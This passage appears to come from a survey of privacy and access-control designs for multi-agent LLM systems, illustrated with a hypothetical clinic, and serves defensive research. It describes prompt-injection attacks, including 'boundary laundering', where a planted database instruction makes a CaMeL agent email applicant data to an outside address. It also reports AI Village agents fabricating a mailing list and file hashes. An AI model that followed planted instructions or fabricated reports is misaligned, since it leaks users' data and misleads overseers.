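| Travel Agent: no analysis of customer data without consent | not reported | 0% | not applicable |

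Task completion does not apply where the correct response was to stop the action. The only completion rate reported without policies, for HospitalGPT, was also 100%. Maris added an average of 1.13 seconds per request. Running time increased by 1.1% in OptiGuide and by 9.3% in Travel Agent, which needed far more checks.

In HospitalGPT, the group chat had usually delivered the data to the attacker already, so the attacker gained nothing by asking for it. The hotel agent received passport numbers and dates of birth that only the flight agent needed. Developers could remove much of this exposure by not broadcasting every message.

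The zeros are limited evidence, because the policies named the same fields and recipients that the tests scored. A rule that masks the "phone" field will block any phone number in that field. The tests show that the checks can run without disrupting these tasks, but not what happens when an agent puts a private fact in an unexpected field. Unlike ARM, Maris runs inside the agents' own framework, so an agent that can run code on the same machine might find a way around it. The developers did not test such an agent.

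### Three agents and a secret

Maris depends on someone deciding in advance which fields are private. That is impossible with a meeting transcript, for example, because it has no fields and the same remark may be fine for one reader to see but not another. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make this judgement.

The main test of 1-2-3 Check comes from ConfAIde, a benchmark based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In one of the benchmark's example meetings, Alice reminds her colleagues of a surprise birthday party for Kate and mentions that a project is due on August 15. Kate joins later. A model must then write a summary for everyone, including Kate, that gives the deadline but doesn't mention the party.

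Li and colleagues divided the work among three agents. An extractor listed the events in the transcript, a checker decided which were private, and an "executor" wrote the summary. The researchers varied what the executor could see. The checker passed on either all the events, with the private ones marked, or only the public ones, and the executor either had the transcript or did not. They also tested a single agent, both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to follow the same three steps.

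The table gives the percentage of summaries that leaked the secret, omitted the public fact, or did at least one of the two.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o: leaked | GPT-4o: omitted | GPT-4o: either | Llama 3.1 70B: leaked | Llama 3.1 70B: omitted | Llama 3.1 70B: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0 | 12.0 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 48.5 |
| One agent, step by step | 2.0 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
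| Three agents, private parts marked, transcript | 5.0 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 42.0 |
| Three agents, public parts only, transcript | 15.0 | 9.0 | 23.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Three agents, private parts marked, no transcript | 8.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 31.5 |
| Three agents, public parts only, no transcript | 15.0 | 8.5 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

The paper's main result for ConfAIde is an 18% reduction in leaks with GPT-4o. The leak rate fell from 23.0% to 5.0%, a drop of 18 percentage points, or more than three quarters of the leaks. But the arrangement that achieved this omitted the public fact more often than the single agent did, and its combined error rate was barely lower.

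On the combined measure, GPT-4o did best when the writer saw marked secrets but no transcript, and Llama did best when the writer saw the public parts and the transcript. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong model can follow the checker's marks, while a weaker one does better when the checker's list omits private material but needs the transcript to recover missing details. The combined rates have margins of error of about five to eight points, so testing more meetings could easily change the ranking of the closer arrangements.

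With GPT-4o, the single agent working step by step leaked less than any of the three-agent arrangements, and with Llama it leaked as little as the best of them. So the reason to use several agents is that they keep more of the public information. However, three agents used 896 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per summary, compared with 641 for the step-by-step agent and 166 for the ordinary one. They were also slower with GPT-4o, taking 24 seconds per summary instead of four.

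Even in the "public parts only" arrangement, a writer with the transcript can read about Kate's party there, so the checker's list is only advice on what to include. A reference monitor would have to sit between the transcript and the writer, with no way to bypass it. However, removing the transcript left GPT-4o's leak rate in this arrangement at 15.0%, which suggests that the secrets also reached the writer through what the other agents passed on.

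PrivacyLens, the second benchmark, tests actions instead of summaries. In one scenario, a lawyer asks an agent to write a Facebook post about his recent work, and his notes include details of a client's pending embezzlement case. Li and colleagues report that using three agents reduced leaks by 19 percentage points with GPT-4o, while average helpfulness hardly changed. With GPT-4.1, the share of actions without a leak rose from 71.2% to 89.7%. The o3 model avoided leaks in more than 92% of cases but scored under 1.6 out of 3 for helpfulness, so it may have avoided some leaks only because it failed to do the task.

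### How an early error spreads

In one version with two agents, the extractor both listed the events and classified them. Running on Llama, it classified Kate's party as public and concluded that the meeting had contained no private events. The writer had the transcript and could have noticed the mistake, but it announced the party in a summary addressed to Kate and ended by stating that the meeting had disclosed nothing confidential. A manager who relied on that statement would have had no reason to look further.

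Adding a checker gave the system another chance to correct such errors. When the checker passed on only public material, it was the agent that removed the private information in an average of 72% of successful removals across six models, and the writer removed it in the rest. Between 3% and 24% of the final summaries still leaked private information, depending on the model.

Omissions also spread from one agent to the next. In 67% to 95% of the cases where public information went missing, it first disappeared at the extractor. In one meeting, the checker removed a secret about Kate's possible transfer but also dropped the August 15 deadline. The writer had no transcript, so it could not restore the deadline.

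An agent that receives only what its task requires has less to leak, but these cases show that it is also less able to notice another agent's mistakes. Leak rates alone do not measure this drawback of data minimisation. In the ConfAIde tests, the checker could correct the extractor because it had the transcript. A clinic that wants one agent to check another's work has to consider this when deciding what information to give the checking agent.

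### Giving part of an answer

As *Kairos* explains, whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody could specify in advance and on origins that a monitor can only estimate. A monitor that can only approve or refuse actions will therefore lean towards refusing legitimate work or towards letting attacks through. Kairos can hold some actions back while it waits for a decision. If an action is refused, Kairos has to tell the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the action had succeeded.

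Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, propose changing the answer instead. Their framework, Agent Access Control, would set how much to reveal according to who is asking, their relationship with the agent, the setting, the purpose of the request and any laws or norms that apply. It could redact names, summarise a document without its figures or describe a sensitive detail in general terms.

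In one example, two employees ask an agent to summarise the same quarterly financial report. Alice, a senior manager preparing for a board meeting, gets specific figures and client information. Bob, a junior analyst, gets an overview that omits the sensitive figures and client names and mentions the company's plans only in general terms, as exploring new markets. The overview lets Bob do some of his work, whereas a refusal would have given him no information.

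This position paper contains no experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues argue that a separate component should make these decisions, because hidden instructions can manipulate the model doing the main task. They recommend combining a language model, which can interpret the situation, with formal rules that people can verify. But they also suggest training the main agent further to build in access control, which they consider the only way to make it fast enough for real-time use. That would give up much of the separation their security argument depends on. They acknowledge that suitable policy languages and tests do not yet exist.

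A model that decides how much to reveal can misjudge the requester's role or be misled by a false explanation of why they need the data. Its summary may imply the fact it was supposed to hide, or its paraphrase may change the meaning. Bob also can't tell from a fluent summary that anything is missing, whereas Maris's "[MASKED]" makes the omission visible. The placeholder does reveal that something private exists, and *Causality Laundering* examines leaks through refusals. For an overseer, the placeholder is clearly better, because the clinic's manager needs to know where a filter shortened the trace she is reading so that she can ask for the original.

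### A diagnosis in other words

Suppose the clinic's records agent writes this to the scheduling agent: "Please book 30 minutes with a cardiologist for Maria Lopez within two weeks. Ground floor if possible, since her heart no longer pumps as it should." The scheduling agent needs everything except the last clause, which reveals her heart failure without naming it.

AG2 now offers its own version of Maris, in which a developer chooses between detection by fixed character patterns and detection by a language model. The documentation recommends patterns for things like phone numbers and a model for anything that depends on meaning. The clinic could also use strict message types, as in the original Maris.

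| Filter | What it does with the message | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search for "heart failure" and its diagnostic code | Finds neither and delivers the message | Any new wording gets through |
| Message type with fields for name, length, specialty, deadline and floor | Leaves no place for the clause | Someone must foresee every field the task needs, and a free-text "notes" field would let the diagnosis in |
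| Language model | Can recognise the diagnosis and pass on only "ground floor if possible" | It may miss the clause, obey a hidden instruction or remove the deadline as well |

Patterns can also stop harmless messages. One of AG2's example rules sends any text containing a digit for security review. It would catch this message because of the "30", but would let the diagnosis through if the agent had written "thirty".

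AgentLeak's scoring caught far more leaks with a language model than with pattern searches alone, but that model was looking for private facts the researchers already knew. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter had to find the facts itself, and it missed more than half of those that were sensitive because of their meaning.

For a routine booking, the clinic should prefer the strict message type because it does not depend on recognising the diagnosis. A letter to a patient or a summary of a consultation needs free text, and of the three filters, only a model might catch a paraphrase of the diagnosis. Fixed rules can still limit who receives the letter, so that an error by the model does not expose the letter to every agent.

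These filters all assume that agents communicate in text, but agents can also share their models' internal states, which neither text filters nor human readers can inspect. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) reconstructed private inputs from unprotected states with success rates of 76% to 90%. A privacy method that works on agents' outputs barely reduced those rates.

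## Shared memory with read and write permissions

In 2025, four AI agents in a project called AI Village decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Agents in the project pursue a goal for two hours a day, and each has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet misread this as an instruction to create one, and saved an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

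Creating that file was a state change that could inform other agents without any message. An agent that opened the folder would find a file whose name implied that somebody had exported 93 contacts. A filter that reads only messages would have missed it. The error also spread in other ways, since the agents discussed the list in the chat and copied it into their own memories. The recap does not separate these effects. In AI Digest's timeline of the project, one person tells the agents that one of them probably hallucinated the list and that all of them then recorded it. o3 also reported hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that did not exist.

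Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors last. Within a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against its log of actions. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as true. Not everything spreads this way, as all the other agents ignored an illustration for the story that Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed them.

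Read and write permissions alone would not have prevented the search, because all four agents had good reason to write notes about the event. Provenance, a record of where an item came from and who changed it, would have let them check the list's source, which was only o3's own claim.

Most agent software has neither read nor write permissions for shared memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) found that current frameworks either let every agent read everything, which exposes private information, or give each agent a separate store, which stops agents from learning from one another. It recommends role-based permissions as a compromise and calls them unexplored, though a team at Accenture had published such a design in 2025.

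### Permissions that follow each memory

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed for organisations where several people use the same agents with different permissions. It stores the permissions in two graphs. One links each user to the agents they may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as databases and tools. Both graphs can change at any time. Every stored memory carries a permanent record of the user who prompted it, the agents that contributed, the resources they used and when it was created.

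Let A(u, t) be the agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) the resources that agent a may use. For a memory m, let A(m) and R(m) be the agents and resources in its record. Agent a may read m on behalf of user u only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

To use a memory, the user must currently have access to every agent that helped produce it, and the agent reading it must currently have access to every resource used to produce it. Private memories are available only to the user who prompted them, while shared memories are available to anyone who meets these conditions.

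One of the paper's examples shows how this works. User 5 asked how humidity affects the colour of irradiated wood during heat treatment. The chemistry agent answered, and the system saved a shared memory about how moisture speeds up the breakdown of wood. User 2 later asked what moisture does to insulating paper, and the system reused that memory. Suppose its record lists the chemistry agent and the chemistry articles. At a time when both users may call all five agents, the test for user 2 is

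{chemistry agent} ⊆ {chemistry, energy, paper and wood, ceramics, physics agents} and {chemistry articles} ⊆ {chemistry articles}.

Both conditions hold, so the chemistry agent may read the memory. In the next phase of the experiment, user 5 loses the chemistry agent and user 2 keeps it. If user 5 now repeats the original question, the first condition becomes

{chemistry agent} ⊆ {energy, paper and wood, ceramics, physics agents},

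which is false. The system withholds the memory from user 5, whose own question produced it, while user 2 can go on using it. Nothing has been deleted, and user 5 could read it again if the permission came back. User 5 may also still have a private copy. The formula covers both tiers, but the description of the software can be read as applying the test only to shared memories.

The permission test is exact, but the content of a shared memory depends on GPT-4o, which writes the new memories after each answer. For the shared tier, it is prompted to remove details about the user. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes hallucinate or violate the policy.

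R(m) lists only the resources an agent used while it produced m, so it misses resources whose content reached m through earlier memories. If the chemistry agent answers user 2 entirely from memory, without searching its articles, the new memory gets an empty R(m), even though its content came from the articles. If the agent later lost access to the articles, the new memory would still pass the test. To prevent this, the system could give each new memory the join of the labels on everything the agent had read.

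In the experiments, the main benefit was that agents often answered from memory. In the first experiment, five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memories cut searches of the articles by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and accuracy stayed above 90%. In the second, four users with different roles worked on 200 invented business projects. Sharing memories again reduced calls to outside resources, but there were no reference answers to measure quality against.

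The third experiment changed permissions over time. Five users asked the same 100 science questions in each of nine phases, while the researchers first added links between users and agents and then removed them.

| Phase | User–agent links | Accuracy | Resource calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Fifth (full access) | 25 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Sixth | 20 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
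| Ninth | 5 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Rezazadeh and colleagues present the falling number of calls as a gain in efficiency, but it also means that by the end, agents hardly consulted the original articles and relied on stored memories or what the model already knew. With five links, only 20 of the 100 questions had a matching specialist available to the user who asked, yet accuracy was 0.37. The extra correct answers may not reflect a leak, because a chemistry agent can know something about wood. But the researchers checked only that users reached the agents and resources open to them at the time. They did not check whether the text of the shared memories revealed material from sources that a user could no longer access, and they never withdrew a resource from an agent.

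### Updates, contradictions and a missing check

Collaborative Memory controls who may read a memory but has no rule for choosing between two memories that conflict. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) treats shared memory as a distributed database, in which updates have to reach every agent and newer facts have to replace older ones. The paper's memory service, MemClaw, stores each item with its writer, its status, a link to any item it replaces, and a scope of one agent, a group of agents or a whole customer organisation. The researchers tested the live service and published the event logs.

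The tests showed that an agent without permission to read across groups could fetch another group's item if it knew the item's ID. When an agent requested an item by ID instead of searching for it, MemClaw identified the agent but then checked only whether it belonged to the right organisation. The developers fixed this the next day. In new tests, all 36 attempts by agents without the permission failed, and all 36 by agents with it succeeded. MemClaw now responds to a forbidden request as if the item did not exist, so that the refusal does not reveal whether the item exists.

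Search had a different weakness. When the researchers searched for items outside the searcher's scope, with a filter set to the searcher's own group, 72 of 164 searches still returned the item. They used a credential valid for the whole organisation, so the result shows that the filter was unreliable but not that a restricted agent would have received the items. In a later test of how updates spread, 80 searches from other groups returned nothing outside their scope, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

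Within a group, agents found new facts in 117 of 120 attempts, and missed the other three because similar facts ranked higher. The median delay before a new fact became searchable was 0.83 seconds, about as long as a single search takes, though the researchers timed only eight facts. MemClaw keeps this delay short by fully processing each item before confirming the save, which makes the writer wait. The median wait was 1.8 seconds, but under heavy load the slowest 1% of writes took 19 seconds or more.

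MemClaw had more trouble with contradictions. When it had accepted two conflicting facts, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. However, it rejected 206 of the 400 test writes as duplicates before it could compare them. For example, "Ms Lopez's appointment is on Tuesday" and "Ms Lopez's appointment is on Thursday" differ by one word, so a duplicate filter may well reject the second, and every agent will keep finding the first. Repetitive test data caused some of the rejections, but Margalit and colleagues could not say how many.

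Even a successful update reaches only the agents that reread the entry. If the clinic's scheduling agent read "Tuesday" an hour ago, "Tuesday" is still in its context, and the agent may put that outdated day in the patient's letter.

MemClaw's best result was on provenance. The researchers stored 50 chains of four linked notes, and MemClaw traced every chain back to the right writers. The test program supplied the links, so the result shows only that MemClaw preserves a record of where a note came from. o3 and the agents working with it would first have had to create that record. The developers were also testing their own product, in a single customer account and without comparing it to a rival system.

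### Letting a model decide what is private

Both designs need someone to set permissions. Microsoft's Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, hand part of that job to a language model, which labels each new memory as private or public. Personal preferences, health and money suggest a private label, while team deadlines, announcements and shared resources suggest a public one. If v(m) is the label on memory m, then user u may read m when

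v(m) = public, or v(m) = private and u owns m.

AIM enforces this rule inside the search index, so other users' private memories never enter the ranking and no later step has to remove them. When AIM checks for duplicates, it also compares a new private memory only with the same user's private memories, because a "duplicate" result could otherwise reveal what someone else had stored.

AIM's rule restricts access by user but not by agent. If the clinic's records agent saved Maria Lopez's diagnosis as private to her, the scheduling agent could retrieve it whenever it was working on her behalf. AIM would keep her diagnosis from other patients, but it would not limit each agent to what its task requires. Collaborative Memory can set that limit because its test includes the agent's own resources.

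To test AIM, Johnson and colleagues built MUMBench, a hand-checked set of 672 synthetic interactions by 93 users. AIM had to label memories and decide when to create, read, update or delete them.

| Model running AIM | Correct label | Exactly the right operations | Right operations, allowing for earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.0% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
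| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 55.2% | 65.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.8% | 54.8% | 61.9% |

The paper's headline figures combine GPT-5.4's labels with GPT-5.4-mini's operations, so no single model achieved both. The labelling scores also weight two errors equally, although one is more serious. Marking a public memory private only makes it less useful, but marking a private memory public opens it to every user, and the index's filter will not block it. The low scores for operations also matter for privacy, because one of the operations is deleting a memory when a user asks.

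Public memories can spread false information, as in the AI Village, because any user can add one and AIM does not check facts. AIM would probably have labelled o3's invented mailing list public and offered it to everyone, since a mailing list for an event looks like a shared resource. Johnson and colleagues suggest checking facts when AIM creates a memory and limiting some public memories to smaller groups. They have not yet validated AIM's method for resolving conflicts.

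### What remains after access is withdrawn

Suppose Maria Lopez objects to the scheduling agent using notes from her medical file, and the clinic withdraws the agent's access. The agent has already read a note about her heart failure. The note may still be in its context, a summary in shared memory may mention it, and a booking that refers to it may be on its way to the calendar company. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain that the effect of withdrawal depends on what the agent has already done with the information. Withdrawal can block future reads, but information already in storage needs separate controls. Only the service carrying out a request can still stop it, and nobody can recall information that has reached a recipient.

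Deleting the original note doesn't solve this either. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a deleted record can survive in summaries made from it. They surveyed 435 works and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to discarding it. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 2,218 checks across 91 long conversations, tests whether agents can help authorised users, refuse others and forget information on request. Its experiments showed a consistent tension between these three goals.

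One response is to track what each memory was derived from. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) links every new memory to the sources and memories used to create it, and normally lets an agent read it only if that agent may read all of them. When someone withdraws a source, the system can follow the links to everything derived from it. It marks those items instead of deleting them, so that an auditor can still see what happened. Before an agent acts, a second check examines the memories that support the action and applies stricter standards to riskier actions.

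Wang and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones on 2,700 synthetic tasks. In 450 of them, someone withdrew a permission partway through. The table shows how often the system still allowed an action that the withdrawal should have stopped and, across all the tasks, how many of the observed attempts to read without authorisation succeeded.

| System | Actions allowed after withdrawal | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
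|---|---|---|
| No shared memory | 39.8% | no attempts |
| Adapted version of Collaborative Memory | 39.8% | 43.1% |
| MAP-Graph | 0% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the check before actions | 35.1% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without controls on derived items | 39.8% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without read permissions | 0% | 100% |

The adapted Collaborative Memory allowed the same number of these actions as a system with no shared memory. Its weakness here was therefore that it did not check actions, and the figure is little evidence of how well its permission test protects memories. It also simplified the full design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, only sorting items into private and shared tiers and filtering reads.

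The perfect scores should also be read with caution. The test data explicitly labelled private and withdrawn items, and MAP-Graph's rules act on those labels. The model in the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, was also unusually permissive. On a smaller set covering all types of task, the adapted Collaborative Memory allowed forbidden actions in 26.7% of cases with Qwen, but in only 4.3% with GLM-4-9B and 5.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. MAP-Graph still allowed fewer with all three models, at 2.0%, 0.2% and 1.3% respectively.

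Tracking requires a lot of records. For tasks in which four agents each took one turn, the graphs averaged 40 nodes and 247 links, although a reduced version with 71 links worked almost as well. Tracking can also block too much. If the system treats everything in an agent's context as a source, withdrawing one note may disable most of what the agent wrote afterwards. MAP-Graph also reacts only to a formal withdrawal, so it would not have responded when people told the AI Village agents in the chat that the list did not exist.

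Expiry is simpler. If each memory expires after a day, and summaries expire no later than their sources, the clinic does not have to find every copy of Maria's note. However, agents can keep using the copies until they expire. A shorter limit reduces that risk but makes agents look things up again, which loses some of the savings that Rezazadeh and colleagues measured. It may also remove information in the middle of a long task.

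Checking permissions again before each action makes changes to them take effect sooner. The clinic could record which version of a permission authorised each booking and confirm that it still holds just before the agent submits the booking. Each check adds a delay, and the agent cannot proceed if the permission service is down. A check before an action also cannot undo an earlier read. When Wang and colleagues removed the read permissions from MAP-Graph, the check before actions still stopped nearly all forbidden actions, and the share of correct decisions rose from 72.7% to 78.6% because agents had more information. But every observed attempt at unauthorised reading succeeded, so a clinic that judged the system only by its actions would have preferred the version that exposed the files.

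The scheduling agent may also have delegated part of its work to another agent, which can carry on after the clinic withdraws the original permission. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to deal with this. MiniScope cancels temporary credentials that depend on a withdrawn authorisation. VERA keeps a graph of who authorised whom, and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent path still authorises it. VERA's approach avoids stopping an agent that other people legitimately use, but the clinic has to know every path to be sure it has cut off access.

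Requests that the agents have already sent may still take effect after the agents are stopped. If the connection to the calendar company fails before a reply arrives, withdrawing the permission prevents a second attempt, but the first may already have gone through. The clinic has to ask the company whether it has a booking for Maria and what information about her the booking contains.

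## Security labels that travel with data

MAP-Graph records which sources each shared memory came from. Label tracking extends that idea to everything an agent reads, including text that never reaches memory, and uses the labels to decide whether to allow each tool call. Most such systems are designed to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in an email or web page so that an agent mistakes it for an instruction. The same labels can also stop an agent from sending a diagnosis to the calendar company when there has been no attack.

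### How Fides decides on a tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design that surrounds an agent's model with a program that tracks labels. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of people who may read it. When an agent combines data from several sources, only people allowed to read every source may read the result.

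Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to see them, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it may not answer Marco without asking Alex first.

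Fides handles each tool call in five steps:

1. A tool returns data, and Fides labels either the whole result or its separate fields. The sender's address in an email may be trusted while the body is not.
2. Fides compares these labels with the label of the agent's context, which covers everything the model has read so far. If the new data would make that label stricter, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
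3. The model chooses its next tool call. It can pass on the variable by name without seeing what is in it.
4. Fides replaces the name with the data and checks the call against the policy for that tool.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs and its result gets the join of the labels on everything that went into it. If the call fails, Fides blocks it, or a person decides.

Two policies cover most cases. An action with consequences, such as changing a booking, requires a trusted context and trusted arguments. Sending data d to a set of recipients R requires

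R ⊆ readers(d).

An ordinary program makes both comparisons, so persuasive text in an email cannot change the outcome.

Sometimes the model needs to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. Or it can ask a second model that has no tools, and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the task may be to find a meeting request in some emails and add the meeting to a calendar. The first model asks the second whether there is a request and reads only the yes or no. The second model then copies the date and participants into another variable, which the first model passes to the calendar tool without reading. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text, because one bit leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

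Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 planted instructions. Fides carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with labels and checks, but without variables, also carried out none. The variables let the agent complete more of its tasks, as the percentages completed without an attack show.

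| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For instance, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

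No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A clinic has no list of attacks to work from, so it would have to work out for itself which fields an outsider can write to.

The confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is narrower than non-interference. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made. Explicit secrecy means that if two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to anyone who sees only public data. If the clinic changed Maria Lopez's diagnosis and repeated the same calls, the public part of the calendar would be the same.

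However, the agent might have made different calls if the diagnosis had been different. If it searches the cardiology calendar for Maria and the dermatology calendar for somebody else, the calendar company learns something about their diagnoses. Explicit secrecy does not cover such leaks, or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because full non-interference would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after one that might have read a secret. Their proof treats the model as deterministic, and their design assumes that the user, the tools' code and the labels can be trusted.

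The checks also do not ensure that an agent's decisions are sound. In one banking task, the agent was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which were in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for, which no policy forbade.

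### CaMeL and handoffs between agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, processes the data when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check policies before tool calls.

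To book an appointment, the program might fetch the patient's letter, have the second model extract the preferred time of day, and search the calendar. If the letter contains the sentence "Cancel all of Dr Chen's appointments", the extracted time may be wrong, but no appointments will be cancelled because the program has no step for that. The program also cannot respond to anything its author did not foresee. A Fides agent can open a variable and change its plan, but doing so results in a stricter label.

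This protection does not automatically extend to a team of CaMeL agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three such agents, running on GPT-5.2, to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as instructions from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction in the request and wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and to the outside address.

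Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They proved that if agents are free to put tool results into their instructions to one another, every hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool has this weakness for some request.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, removes that freedom by dividing each handoff into two channels. One carries a message containing the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries the data as variables, which only the receiving agent's program can fetch while it runs. In the clinic, the message might be "Book an appointment with the details provided", while the length, specialty, deadline and any wording from the patient's letter would be variables. The interpreter must reject any message that depends on a tool's output. Labels stay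 attached to the variables, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies as the sender.

The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialised agents and tested five models. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering. This rate probably understates the danger, because the benchmark reuses attacks written for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

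Most of the drop in task completion came from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL reduced it by an average of 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

As in 1-2-3 Check, agents that could not see the original data missed one another's mistakes. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a different period. The orchestrator had written its program before the data arrived, so it carried on with the wrong data.

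None of these tests used confidentiality policies. They measured whether an attacker could change the agents' plans, so they provide little evidence about whether private data would have stayed private. Multi-CaMeL also requires every agent except the first to have exactly one parent, so it does not yet cover shared memory or agents that message each other as equals. Its interpreter misses some indirect influences. If untrusted data determines whether the program changes a value, the interpreter may still treat that value as trusted and allow it in a message.

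### One record and a harmless question

Fides and CaMeL hide data from models because once a model has read labeled data, the label is hard to remove. Suppose the clinic uses only two confidentiality labels, O for ordinary information and M for medical information, with O ≤ M. The calendar company may receive only O. The orchestrator reads everything directly, without variables, and makes four tool calls.

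| Tool call | Label of the orchestrator's context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the clinic's opening hours | O | Allowed |
| Ask the calendar company for Friday's free slots | O | Allowed |
| Fetch Maria Lopez's medical record | O ⊔ M = M | Allowed |
| Ask the calendar company whether its service will run on the public holiday | M | Blocked, since M ≤ O is false |

The last question is not about Maria, and a message filter would find nothing private in it. But the label check does not examine the wording, and it cannot rule out that the question depended on the record. The orchestrator might be asking about the holiday because a patient urgently needs a slot.

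If the orchestrator had asked its question before fetching the record, the question would have gone through. If it keeps its memory between tasks, it will also start the next patient's booking at M. Under Fides, the record could stay in a variable and the context would remain at O, as long as the orchestrator didn't need to read the record to decide what to do.

Finer labels would help only if the system could tell which parts of the context a model had used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a language model processes one stream of text that may mix many sources, whereas ordinary programs keep data in separate variables and files.

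### Label creep and the shape of the network

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far labels spread through different networks of agents. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. They distributed the calls among the agents at random and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or forwarded information with a high label, permanently took on the high label.

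They defined the loss of utility as

L = (tool calls with a high label) / (all tool calls).

This counts both the calls that introduce a high label and those that an agent makes while it has one. During the clinic's morning, two of the four calls had the label M, so L = 50%. Asking about the holiday before fetching the record would have reduced L to 25%.

Some loss is unavoidable, because a call that depends on a sensitive result has to carry its label. Gregory and colleagues therefore measured each network's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of an ideal network in which agents have a direct link exactly when they need each other's results. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess loss was roughly as follows. Each network's shape determines its number of links.

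| Network | Links | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star: all messages pass through an additional orchestrator | 5 | 5 points |
| Hierarchy: two managers and a supervisor pass messages on | 7 | 4 points |
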